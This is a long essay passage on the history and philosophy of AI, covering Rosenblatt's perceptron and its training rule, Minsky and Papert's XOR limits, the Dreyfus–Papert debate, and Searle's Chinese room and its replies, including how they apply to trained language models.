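If the output is 0 and should have been 1, the trainer adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. If the output is 1 and should have been 0, the trainer subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by 1. If the output is correct, the trainer changes nothing.

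Suppose the unit has to learn OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. The weights and threshold start at 0, and the trainer goes through the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) again and again. The unit makes four errors:

| Input | Output | Correct answer | New w<sub>1</sub> | New w<sub>2</sub> | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
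| (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With both weights at 1 and the threshold at 0, the machine classifies all four inputs correctly. Nobody programmed the rule for OR into it or chose the final weights.

Rosenblatt's book includes a convergence theorem. If any setting of the weights and threshold classifies all the examples correctly, the rule reaches such a setting after a finite number of errors. Albert Novikoff published a tighter proof in 1962, according to *The Perceptron*, an online chapter on the Cornell project that shares its title with Rosenblatt's paper. The proof treats the threshold as one more weight. Take a list of weights that works, scaled to length 1, and suppose it gets every example right by a margin of at least γ. Each correction then moves the machine's weights at least γ further in the direction of that solution. But corrections follow only errors, when the current weights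 point the wrong way for the example, so each adds at most R<sup>2</sup> to the square of their length, where R is the length of the longest input. After k errors the weights reach at least kγ in the right direction and are at most R√k long. The first number cannot be larger than the second, so

k ≤ (R/γ)<sup>2</sup>

The theorem covers only the training examples, and only when some setting gets all of them right.

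### What the Navy announced and what the machine did

The Office of Naval Research paid for the work on the perceptron and presented it at a press conference in Washington on 7 July 1958. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron on an IBM 704, a general-purpose digital computer, and the Navy promised a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes part of this prediction to Rosenblatt, who reportedly said it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.

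The purpose-built version, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors. *The machine that learned too early* reports that it told squares from circles with 99.8 per cent accuracy. It also told the letter X from the letter E without error after 20 training examples. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher shows the machine slides of faces and flips a switch marked "wrong" or "right". The machine mistakes George Harrison of the Beatles, who had long hair, for a woman, and the researcher flips the switch to "wrong". The machine had only one of the abilities on the Navy's list, a very limited form of sight.

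In the preface to his 1961 book, Rosenblatt blamed the newspapers for exaggerating what the perceptron could do. He compared them to "happy bloodhounds" and insisted that the perceptron was first of all a model of the brain. This was only partly fair, because he had made bold claims himself. In the summer of 1958, he announced in his laboratory's magazine that there would soon be a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). He thought perceptrons might one day translate speech, write abstracts of scientific papers and land aircraft, though he did not expect practical uses soon. In the same article, he made a much more modest prediction that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new square or circle correctly with probability 0.85.

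He had also stated the machine's main limitation in *The Perceptron*, submitted in April, before the press conference. A perceptron could learn to name an object's colour if it appeared on the left and its shape if it appeared on the right. But identifying "the object left of the square" would generally be too difficult, because the answer depends on a relation between two objects. He thought this would take a system "more advanced in principle".

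### Exclusive or

A single response unit fails at something much simpler than that. Exclusive or, or XOR, is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit that computed it would have to satisfy four conditions:

1. (0,0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
2. (1,0) must give 1, so w<sub>1</sub> > θ.
3. (0,1) must give 1, so w<sub>2</sub> > θ.
4. (1,1) must give 0, so w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, which means that no amount of training can find weights that work.

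Three units can compute exclusive or (XOR). The first fires if x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> > 0, which is OR, and the second fires if x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> > 1, which is AND. The third subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and fires if the result is above 0. For (1,1) the result is 1 − 1 = 0, so the third unit does not fire, as XOR requires.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They allowed the units before the last one to compute anything at all from the points they could see. *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, a university course page, gives their definition. For a picture X, the machine answers 1 exactly when

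Σ α<sub>i</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(X) > θ

Here each φ<sub>i</sub> is a yes-or-no test of a limited part of the picture, and α<sub>i</sub> is its weight. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of lit points is odd only if at least one of its tests looks at every point. XOR is the smallest case, with two points. They also proved that with any fixed limit on the number of points per test, the machine cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece once the grid is large enough.

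These theorems apply to machines that combine a layer of tests in a single weighted sum. Minsky and Papert did not prove that larger networks, with several layers of adjustable units, would have the same limits. They judged intuitively that extending the machines in this way would be sterile, and called for research to confirm or reject that judgement. Researchers knew that larger networks could compute XOR if someone set the weights by hand, but training them was difficult. A wrong answer at the output does not show which of the earlier units should have behaved differently, and with all-or-nothing units a slight change to one connection usually leaves the answer unchanged. A chapter of Rosenblatt's 1961 book gives procedures for adjusting the earlier connections by passing errors backwards, but he found no generally reliable method. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*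 (Olazaran, 1993) treats this training problem as the lagging part that held back the whole field.

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran argues that this reading became official because researchers working on symbolic programs had by then gained the field's funding and authority, and that the technical results allowed other interpretations. Papert (1988) complained that the usual history had given him a role in a fairy tale. Olazaran's account fits the mathematics, since the book's judgement that networks with several trained layers would be sterile was a forecast, offered without proof. Work on such networks revived in the 1980s.

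### Simon's four predictions

Herbert Simon was one of the founders of artificial intelligence and worked on symbolic programs with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. In a talk in 1957 he said that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the talk. Simon predicted that within ten years:

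1. a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

None of this had happened by the end of 1967. A ten-year-old novice beat the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves in October 1960. By 1967 the best program could play creditably in tournaments, but far below championship level. In mathematics, a geometry program had proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. A reviewer praised it for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. No computer composition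 had the standing with critics that Simon predicted, although this prediction is harder to judge because he did not say which critics or how many. Programs became an important tool in psychology, but most theories did not take the form of programs.

Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser were more cautious. Their article "Pattern Recognition by Machine" (1960) described programs that recognised hand-printed letters by testing for features chosen in advance. They complained that no program could generate its own test features, so each was limited by its programmer's ingenuity. They could "barely guess" how anyone would overcome this. Dreyfus pointed out that a later program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler did generate and evaluate its own features, though it recognised only five letters. The perceptron had a version of the same problem, because its association units were randomly wired feature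 tests and training decided only how much each test counted.

### Dreyfus's report

In 1964 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, gave a talk on the state of the field at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and RAND published his report the next year. He thought philosophers had been discussing imaginary robots, and asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. He repeatedly found early success followed by optimism and then by unexpected difficulty.

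Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former champion of Connecticut, but chess programs still played badly after nine years, though they had moved from a reduced board to a full one. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic by using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search. Hao Wang's program then proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. The more ambitious General Problem Solver could solve puzzles about missionaries and cannibals, but Newell admitted in 1962 that most of the problems in organising such programs were still unsolved.

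Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in ten years. Programs could easily store a dictionary, but they could not use context to choose between a word's meanings. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of a boy who has been looking for his toy box: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows how large toy boxes and writing pens are, and so takes "pen" to mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, and that trying to give a computer an encyclopedia of everything people know was hopeless.

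Dreyfus argued that progress in these three fields required success in the fourth, pattern recognition. He quotes a chess player thinking aloud, who notices that an opposing rook is undefended and only then starts working through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers well under a hundred positions before a move, so the player can hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Something about the whole board drew the player's attention to it. Similarly, someone with a logic problem sees which features matter before trying any steps, and a reader sees which meaning fits the situation. The programs could search, but people had to decide where searching was worthwhile.

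He named three human capacities that he thought programs lacked:

- *Fringe consciousness* lets things we are not attending to affect how we see the thing we are attending to. The player never considers most of the board explicitly, but it makes the rook look interesting.
- *Discrimination between the essential and the accidental* lets us see the structure of a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned its proofs, but they first sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves.
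- *Ambiguity tolerance* lets us make a meaning only as precise as we need. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, who may be a mile away.

Together, he thought, these let people recognise faces and artistic styles without going through a list of features.

Dreyfus argued that the difficulties were permanent because a digital computer handles only separate, definite pieces of information, while in daily life there is no end to the facts that might matter. A bet on a horse usually depends on its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally on whether it is allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. In his view, a program that examined every such fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus quotes Descartes's remark that reason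 is a universal instrument, and his own argument is close to Descartes's test of action.

He then sorted intelligent activities into four classes:

| Class | What it is like | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter; people learn by repetition | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Good |
| Non-formal | Everything depends on unstated context; people learn from clear examples | Riddles, real translation, recognising varied or distorted patterns | None |
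| Simple formal | Rules are exact, and calculation is manageable | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal | Rules are exact, but the possibilities are too many to go through | Chess, go, proofs in harder mathematics | Slight |

He thought researchers were wrong to treat success in the first and third classes as a step towards the other two. He compared them to alchemists, whose early success with quicksilver persuaded them that they would eventually make gold.

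### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied at length and with little patience. He said that Dreyfus took most of his examples from an anthology of early papers and then concluded that nothing had happened since. According to Papert, Dreyfus treated a few small experiments, some on programs full of errors, as evidence about every possible digital computer, and never asked what a machine a thousand or a million times larger could do. Papert also objected that Dreyfus trusted introspection. He argued that how it feels to play chess is no guide to how a machine must play it, and not much of a guide to how the brain does.

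Papert thought the argument about the horse race compares the machine with an imaginary person who never overlooks a relevant fact. Real people do overlook relevant facts, and are sometimes beaten by someone who noticed them. If "intelligence" means never missing anything that matters, neither computers nor people have it.

He looked most closely at the line between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had put checkers among the simple games partly because a program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about 7, against about 30 in chess. Twenty moves ahead in checkers therefore means about

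7<sup>20</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>16</sup>

sequences, and a computer that examined one every microsecond would need some 2,500 years. Both kinds of program have to cut the search short, so the difference is one of degree. This is a good objection to a boundary that was supposed to separate two kinds of activity.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter on artificial intelligence printed the game beside his statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction, and the sentence does read that way. But he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, and that significant developments in chess would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. One loss by an amateur doesn't refute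 those claims, but, as Papert pointed out, it made it much harder to say where the boundary was.

Papert distinguished four barriers to building an intelligent machine: things no finite machine can do, gaps in our theories, lack of money and computing power, and lack of talented people. He thought money and people mattered most, because intelligence depends on a great deal of knowledge and therefore needs a large system.

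### How the forecasts turned out

In the short run, events supported Dreyfus. Rule-based translation stayed poor for decades. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that the field had failed to deliver what it promised, largely because the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast. British funding fell after the report.

Over a longer period, Dreyfus's forecasts about computers did worse than Simon's. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and computers have since proved important theorems too, so Simon's predictions came true, but decades late. Dreyfus had written that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, but no one now beats the best chess programs. Deep Blue won mainly by fast search, which he had thought inadequate. Bar-Hillel was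 also wrong that no "imaginable" program could understand the sentence about the box in the pen, since language models now interpret it easily.

Dreyfus accepted that the brain is a physical device and thought that people might eventually build others that worked like it. In a later paper, quoted by Papert, he says outright that he is arguing only against digital computers. Even that argument went beyond his evidence, which came almost entirely from programs that followed explicit rules or searched explicit lists. He considered whether a digital computer could simulate a brain step by step, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

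Dreyfus overlooked a case in between, a network that runs on a digital computer using exact arithmetic but contains no rule for what makes a face a face or when "pen" means a playpen. Modern networks of this kind learn their own features and how to use context from examples, which is how Dreyfus said people learn the non-formal activities. His diagnosis of rule-based programs has therefore held up much better than his conclusion about digital machines. Papert missed this case too, and classed people who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines as romantic extremists, though he was right that an intelligent system would have to be large. A crude example of such a machine already existed when Dreyfus gave his talk, since Rosenblatt had been running perceptrons on an IBM 704 digital computer by 1958.

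## Searle's Chinese room and the replies to it, 1980 to 2026

By the late 1970s, some researchers claimed that programs that follow explicit rules, the kind Dreyfus had criticised, already understood English. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. In another, he is very pleased with it and leaves the waitress a large tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, readers say no for the first story and yes for the second, although neither mentions eating. The programs could answer such questions too, because people had given them a "script", a description of what normally happens in restaurants.

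Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asked whether a computer running such a program understands the story. He argued against *strong AI*, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He had no objection to *weak AI*, his name for using computers as tools to study the mind, for example by making a hypothesis precise enough to test. He added in a note that Schank was not necessarily committed to strong AI. But Newell and Simon had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings, and Searle took that claim literally.

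### The room

Searle knows no Chinese and doubts that he could even tell Chinese writing from Japanese. He imagines himself locked in a room, where this happens:

1. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.

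In the room, Searle does not know that the people outside call the first batch of Chinese symbols a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and the symbols he hands back the answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and from outside his answers in both languages look equally good. But he understands the English ones, and does not know that the Chinese ones are about a hamburger. Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks in the room.

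Block's machine only looked up stored replies, but Searle's argument doesn't depend on what the rules are. Even if they made up the best program anyone could write, it seems that Searle could still follow them without learning Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the narrow form of the argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
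2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle later added a wider argument, which covers minds in general. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, sets it out as three axioms and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are syntactic, since they specify operations on symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
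2. Human minds have semantic contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore running a program is not the same as having a mind, and is not enough to produce one.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support his third axiom. If symbols and rules were enough for meaning, he argues, he would know what the Chinese symbols mean.

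### Searle's biological view of the mind

Searle argued that nothing can understand solely because it runs a program. He accepted that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines. He even accepted that the brain is a digital computer, in the trivial sense that some program describes what it does. He also allowed that someone might one day build an artificial nervous system that thinks, and for all he knew it could be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

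Searle thought that brain processes cause mental states, much as other organs cause digestion or lactation. Some kinds of thirst, for example, occur when angiotensin II makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus. He argued that an artificial mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's, just as an electric engine needs as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. A program could not supply these powers, in his view, because a simulation has only the form of what it simulates. A simulated stomach cannot digest a pizza, for example, and a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet. He accused believers in strong AI of a hidden dualism because they treat the mind as independent of the brain.

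These comparisons work only if understanding is like digestion or rain. An artificial heart, by contrast, pumps real blood, and a computer that simulates a pocket calculator gives real sums. According to Chalmers, a simulation of something is a real instance of it when being that thing depends only on how the parts are organised. Functionalists think this is true of understanding and Searle disagrees, so neither kind of example can settle the dispute.

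Searle also never said which of the brain's causal powers matter. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, published beside his article in Scientific American, noted that these powers include smelling bad when the brain rots, which an artificial mind presumably would not need. The engineer Carver Mead had already built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, the hearing organ of the inner ear, from electronic circuits. Their output closely resembled that of the real organs, with no neurochemicals involved. The artificial retina shows that a device can do at least some of the work of nervous tissue without the chemistry, though the Churchlands did not think it could see anything, since it had no brain to send its output to. They thought only research could show how much of the brain an artificial mind must copy.

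### Could something other than the man understand?

Searle had presented his example at several universities and collected the objections. He heard the *systems reply* at Berkeley. Its supporters agree that the man does not understand Chinese, but they hold that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands. They therefore deny that the example refutes strong AI. In their view, the system runs the program, and Searle has not addressed whether the system understands.

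Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system would not understand it either.

This inference is faulty. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that when we catch a cricket ball, parts of our brains may solve equations that we can't. Something inside a person can therefore do what the person can't. Others, including Block, compared the man who has memorised the rulebook to a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head. Searle had considered the idea of two subsystems and called it absurd. He wrote that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that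 is all the *man* knows about the symbols, and the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more.

Searle also objected that if input, output and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, because digestion can be described as information processing. But strong AI holds that understanding requires the right program, and nobody thinks a stomach runs a program for Chinese. His stronger objection was that the only reason he could find to believe the system understands was that it would pass Turing's test, and he had devised the example to challenge that test. The systems reply shows a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that anything in the room understands.

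Some critics think that neither the man nor the whole system is what would understand Chinese. The *virtual mind reply*, which Marvin Minsky and others suggested in 1980, is that running the program may create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the man together with his books. Similarly, a games console can run two characters at once, one clever and fluent in Chinese and the other stupid and able to speak only English, without being either of them.

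The philosopher David Cole supported this reply with examples of the conversation. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers will not give Searle's height, breakfast or opinions. If the program also answers in Korean, the Korean answers might include different memories and a denial of any knowledge of Chinese. Cole concludes that any understanding created by running the program would belong to someone other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it.

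That conclusion is conditional. A novelist can also answer questions as a character whose biography differs from her own, without creating a second mind. The comparison is imperfect, because the novelist understands the language she uses and Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but it shows that a distinct biography is not enough to establish a distinct mind. Penrose found the idea of a virtual mind incredible. He imagined a room as large as India, with Indians doing the processing, and thought it very implausible that a disembodied understanding would arise there without affecting anyone's consciousness. This describes what he finds plausible, but it gives defenders of virtual minds no new reason to change their view.

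### The robot and the simulated brain

Critics who make the *robot reply*, which Searle credits to Yale, grant that a computer shut in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means. They propose putting it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can see, move about and hammer nails. This accepts the argument against strong AI as Searle defined it, since running the program would no longer be enough. The critics deny only that computers in general must lack meaning. Searle noticed the concession, but he didn't think the robot would understand either. He imagined himself inside it, receiving some symbols from the camera and handing back some that drive the motors. He would not know that the symbols did this, and would only have more of them to match.

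Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, replied that a man sitting in a robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, which does not show that every kind is wrong. He admitted that nobody knew which kinds were right. In a later paper, he argued that a man who consults a rulebook is not running the program, because in a real computer each symbol directly causes the next step. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. It is less convincing than Fodor's first reply, because a program, as usually understood, can be carried out by a person by hand, as in Turing's paper machine.

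Searle's answer about the man in the robot has the same weakness as his answer about the memorised rulebook. If the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo while Searle followed his instructions inside, nobody would hold him guilty, because he is not the one acting. Similarly, his failure to see what the robot sees doesn't settle what the robot's own states are about. According to many theories of meaning, an internal state is about kiwis if it has the right causal connection with kiwis, whether or not anyone inside the system knows of it. Searle rejected these theories. The psychologist Stevan Harnad accepted the Chinese room argument against programs alone, and it led him to ask how symbols could become connected to the world.

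In the *brain simulator reply*, the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the story and answering the questions. The critics argue that if the speaker understands, the computer must too. Searle found this odd coming from believers in strong AI, because the attraction of strong AI was that one could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaced the rulebook with an enormous set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (a junction between neurons). The man looks up which valves to open, and the Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle considered it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand. He thought that such a simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

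Other writers had already described similar systems made of people. In "The Game", a story that Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961 under the name A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In 1978 Block imagined that every citizen of China has a telephone and a list of numbers to call when it rings. The lists make the pattern of calls match the pattern of neurons firing in a brain in pain. Functionalism holds that pain is whatever plays the right role in a system, so it implies that this *Chinese nation* is in pain, though no citizen feels any. Block was challenging functionalism mainly as an account of felt experience, but we can also ask whether such a system would understand anything.

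In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he didn't understand Chinese, but nobody can report what it is like to be the water pipes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he is now relying on the feeling that waterworks don't understand. Leibniz's mill appeals to the same feeling. Cole reversed the example by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it incredible that together they produce someone who understands English, even though they do.

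The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. You would go on talking as before, but if Searle is right, you would at some stage stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this, but he would also have to accept that nobody could tell at which chip you stopped understanding, since your behaviour would never change and you would keep insisting that you understood every word.

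Searle also considered a *combination reply*, in which a robot has a simulated brain and behaves exactly like a person. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with a mind, as we do with apes and dogs, but only until we learned that a program accounted for everything it did. In the *many mansions reply*, critics say that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes the brain turns out to need. Searle did not object to this, but said that it abandons the claim he was attacking, which was about programs.

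### Other minds and unreliable intuitions

Defenders of the *other minds reply* say that we can tell whether other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so we should judge a computer that behaves as well in the same way. Turing had made this point in 1950. The reply challenges Searle's evidence, because it implies that we could never be justified in saying that a perfect speaker of Chinese lacks understanding. Searle answered briefly that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thought the room shows that, whatever understanding is, the right behaviour can occur without it.

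This is a fair answer for the man, who doesn't need to observe his own behaviour to know that the Chinese means nothing to him. But we need evidence to judge whether anything else understands, and Searle used different standards for different cases. He allowed that Martians might think, but our first evidence of it would presumably be their conversation.

A related objection is that evolution could not have favoured understanding if a system without it could behave exactly like one with it, because natural selection works through what animals do. I see no contradiction with Searle's view, though.

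Animals may simply have come to behave intelligently through brains that understand, even if some other mechanism could have produced the same behaviour.

The *intuition reply* questions the evidence for Searle's premises. Some critics doubt that he could run the program without understanding Chinese. Larry Hauser argued that Searle infers "I understand nothing" from "it seems to me that I understand nothing", although a person might understand something without being aware of it. Most of us would still believe a man who says he cannot read Chinese and cannot tell which symbol means "hamburger".

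The Churchlands instead attacked the axiom that syntax is not enough for semantics. They agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but thought this proved nothing about what other systems of rules and symbols could do. Churchland and Churchland offered a parallel argument:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces are not the same as luminance, and are not enough to produce it.
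4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are not the same as light, and are not enough to produce it.

The Churchlands imagined a critic making this argument in the 1860s, just after James Clerk Maxwell had suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third step, the critic describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The critic's conclusion is still false. The room is dark because the man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, for the waves to be visible. The Churchlands thought that Searle, like this critic, had judged something impossible because he could not imagine it.

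Searle replied that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists could investigate, whereas symbols as such have no effects except to determine the program's next step. He added that symbols have no meaning of their own. In the room, he could read the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window could read them as stock market predictions. He asked which of these meanings the symbols would produce if they produced meaning by themselves.

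Searle's critics replied that a computer running a program is a physical machine in which one state causes another, even though the program has no effects until it is run. Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The chess game example can be answered by comparison with a photograph of Turing, which is still of Turing when someone takes it for a picture of another man. Likewise, on a causal theory of meaning, if a robot produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room" because of where it is, the sentence is about that robot, however a visitor reads it.

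Searle had anticipated part of this answer. He said that if the machine's physics produces the meaning, then strong AI is false, because strong AI treats the physical material as irrelevant. But meaning might come from the way a machine's states cause one another, rather than from symbols alone or a particular material. Silicon, neurons and water pipes might all share the same causal organisation. In the 1990s Searle argued that such organisation exists only relative to an observer, who could interpret the moving molecules of a wall as running a word-processing program. Block and others replied that a computer would have gone into suitably different states if its input had been different, and that this is not true of the wall.

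The axiom is therefore uncontroversial only if "syntax" means abstract patterns, and a running computer is more than an abstract pattern. If "syntax" means the causal organisation of a working machine, the axiom needs further support, which the Chinese room doesn't provide. The luminous room doesn't refute the axiom either, since Maxwell's theory was accepted because electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does, and nobody yet has an equally successful theory of meaning.

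Several critics also attribute our intuition that the room doesn't understand to its slowness. Daniel Dennett argued that a creature too slow to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent, however complex it is. Tim Maudlin disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him with the case of extraterrestrials who think a thousand times faster than we do, since meeting them would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. The room's slowness might explain why it seems not to understand without giving us a reason to think that it does.

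### When nobody writes the rulebook

In Searle's story, programmers write the rules for Chinese, whereas a language model gets its weights from training. The Churchlands thought that Searle's argument did not apply even to the neural networks of 1990, because a network basically turns one list of numbers into another, and handling symbols by rules is just one skill that it may or may not learn. Andy Clark took a similar position in *Microcognition* (1991). He agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but thought that functionalism could survive if it described minds in finer detail, at the level of networks.

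Searle replied with the *Chinese gym*, a hall full of people who speak only English. Each performs the operations of one unit or connection in a network, and together they produce correct answers in Chinese. Nobody in the gym understands any Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what the words mean. Churchland and Churchland answered that no neuron understands English either. They calculated that simulating a whole brain, with about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and some 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. In their view, such a system might well think if it copied all the pathways of a brain.

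Searle granted that mental features might emerge in something so large, but not because of the computation. One man working step by step can carry out any computation that a network performs in parallel. Searle argued that if the man doesn't come to understand Chinese by doing this, the network doesn't understand it just by carrying out the same computation. He was right that the argument applies to networks too. A trained language model is a set of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, and a person could follow the instructions by hand. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, the person would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token, and would learn no Chinese from it. The systems and virtual mind replies also apply to this person, so the disagreement remains.

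Learning does affect another claim Searle made in 1980, that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. The programmers in his story must know Chinese to write good rules, but a company could train a model on Chinese text without employing anyone who reads it, so the developers need not be the source of the meaning. Searle could still attribute the meaning to the people who wrote the text and those who read the output. The philosopher Fred Dretske held instead that a state has genuine content only if it has the right history of natural selection or learning. He agreed with Searle that adding machines do not really add, but his theory allows for genuine content in a machine that acquires its states by learning.

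The journalist Robert Wright thinks that learning makes a much larger difference. He told Fortune (2026) that when he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in 1983, he assumed people would have to build the connection between words and meanings into the machine. *The God Test* (Wright, 2026) gives an example from that time. A listener who hears "John threw a ball for charity" has to work out that John hosted a dance. A network designed by Jerome Feldman would have had separate units for the "hurl" and "host" senses of "threw", and someone who knew English would have had to set up their connections. Today's models start with no information about what any word means, and nobody enters it by hand.

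Wright describes what language models learn as a map. Suppose we place animals on a graph by how deadly and how fast they are, with the rattlesnake at (8, 3), the scorpion at (5, 2) and the tiger at (10, 10). The distance from the rattlesnake to the scorpion is √(3<sup>2</sup> + 1<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 3.2, and from the rattlesnake to the tiger √(2<sup>2</sup> + 7<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 7.3. A language model gives each word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together.

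Wright makes his full case against Searle in the NonZero Newsletter's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, parts of which he reused in his book. He argues that the manuals in the Chinese room only turn strings of symbols into other strings, whereas a language model uses its map of meanings to work out a reply. If Searle objected that the map only relates words to one another, Wright would point to models that also take images, which can identify an apple through a phone's camera and suggest desserts to make with it. He concludes that these systems have semantics as well as syntax, and that the classic form of Searle's argument is dead.

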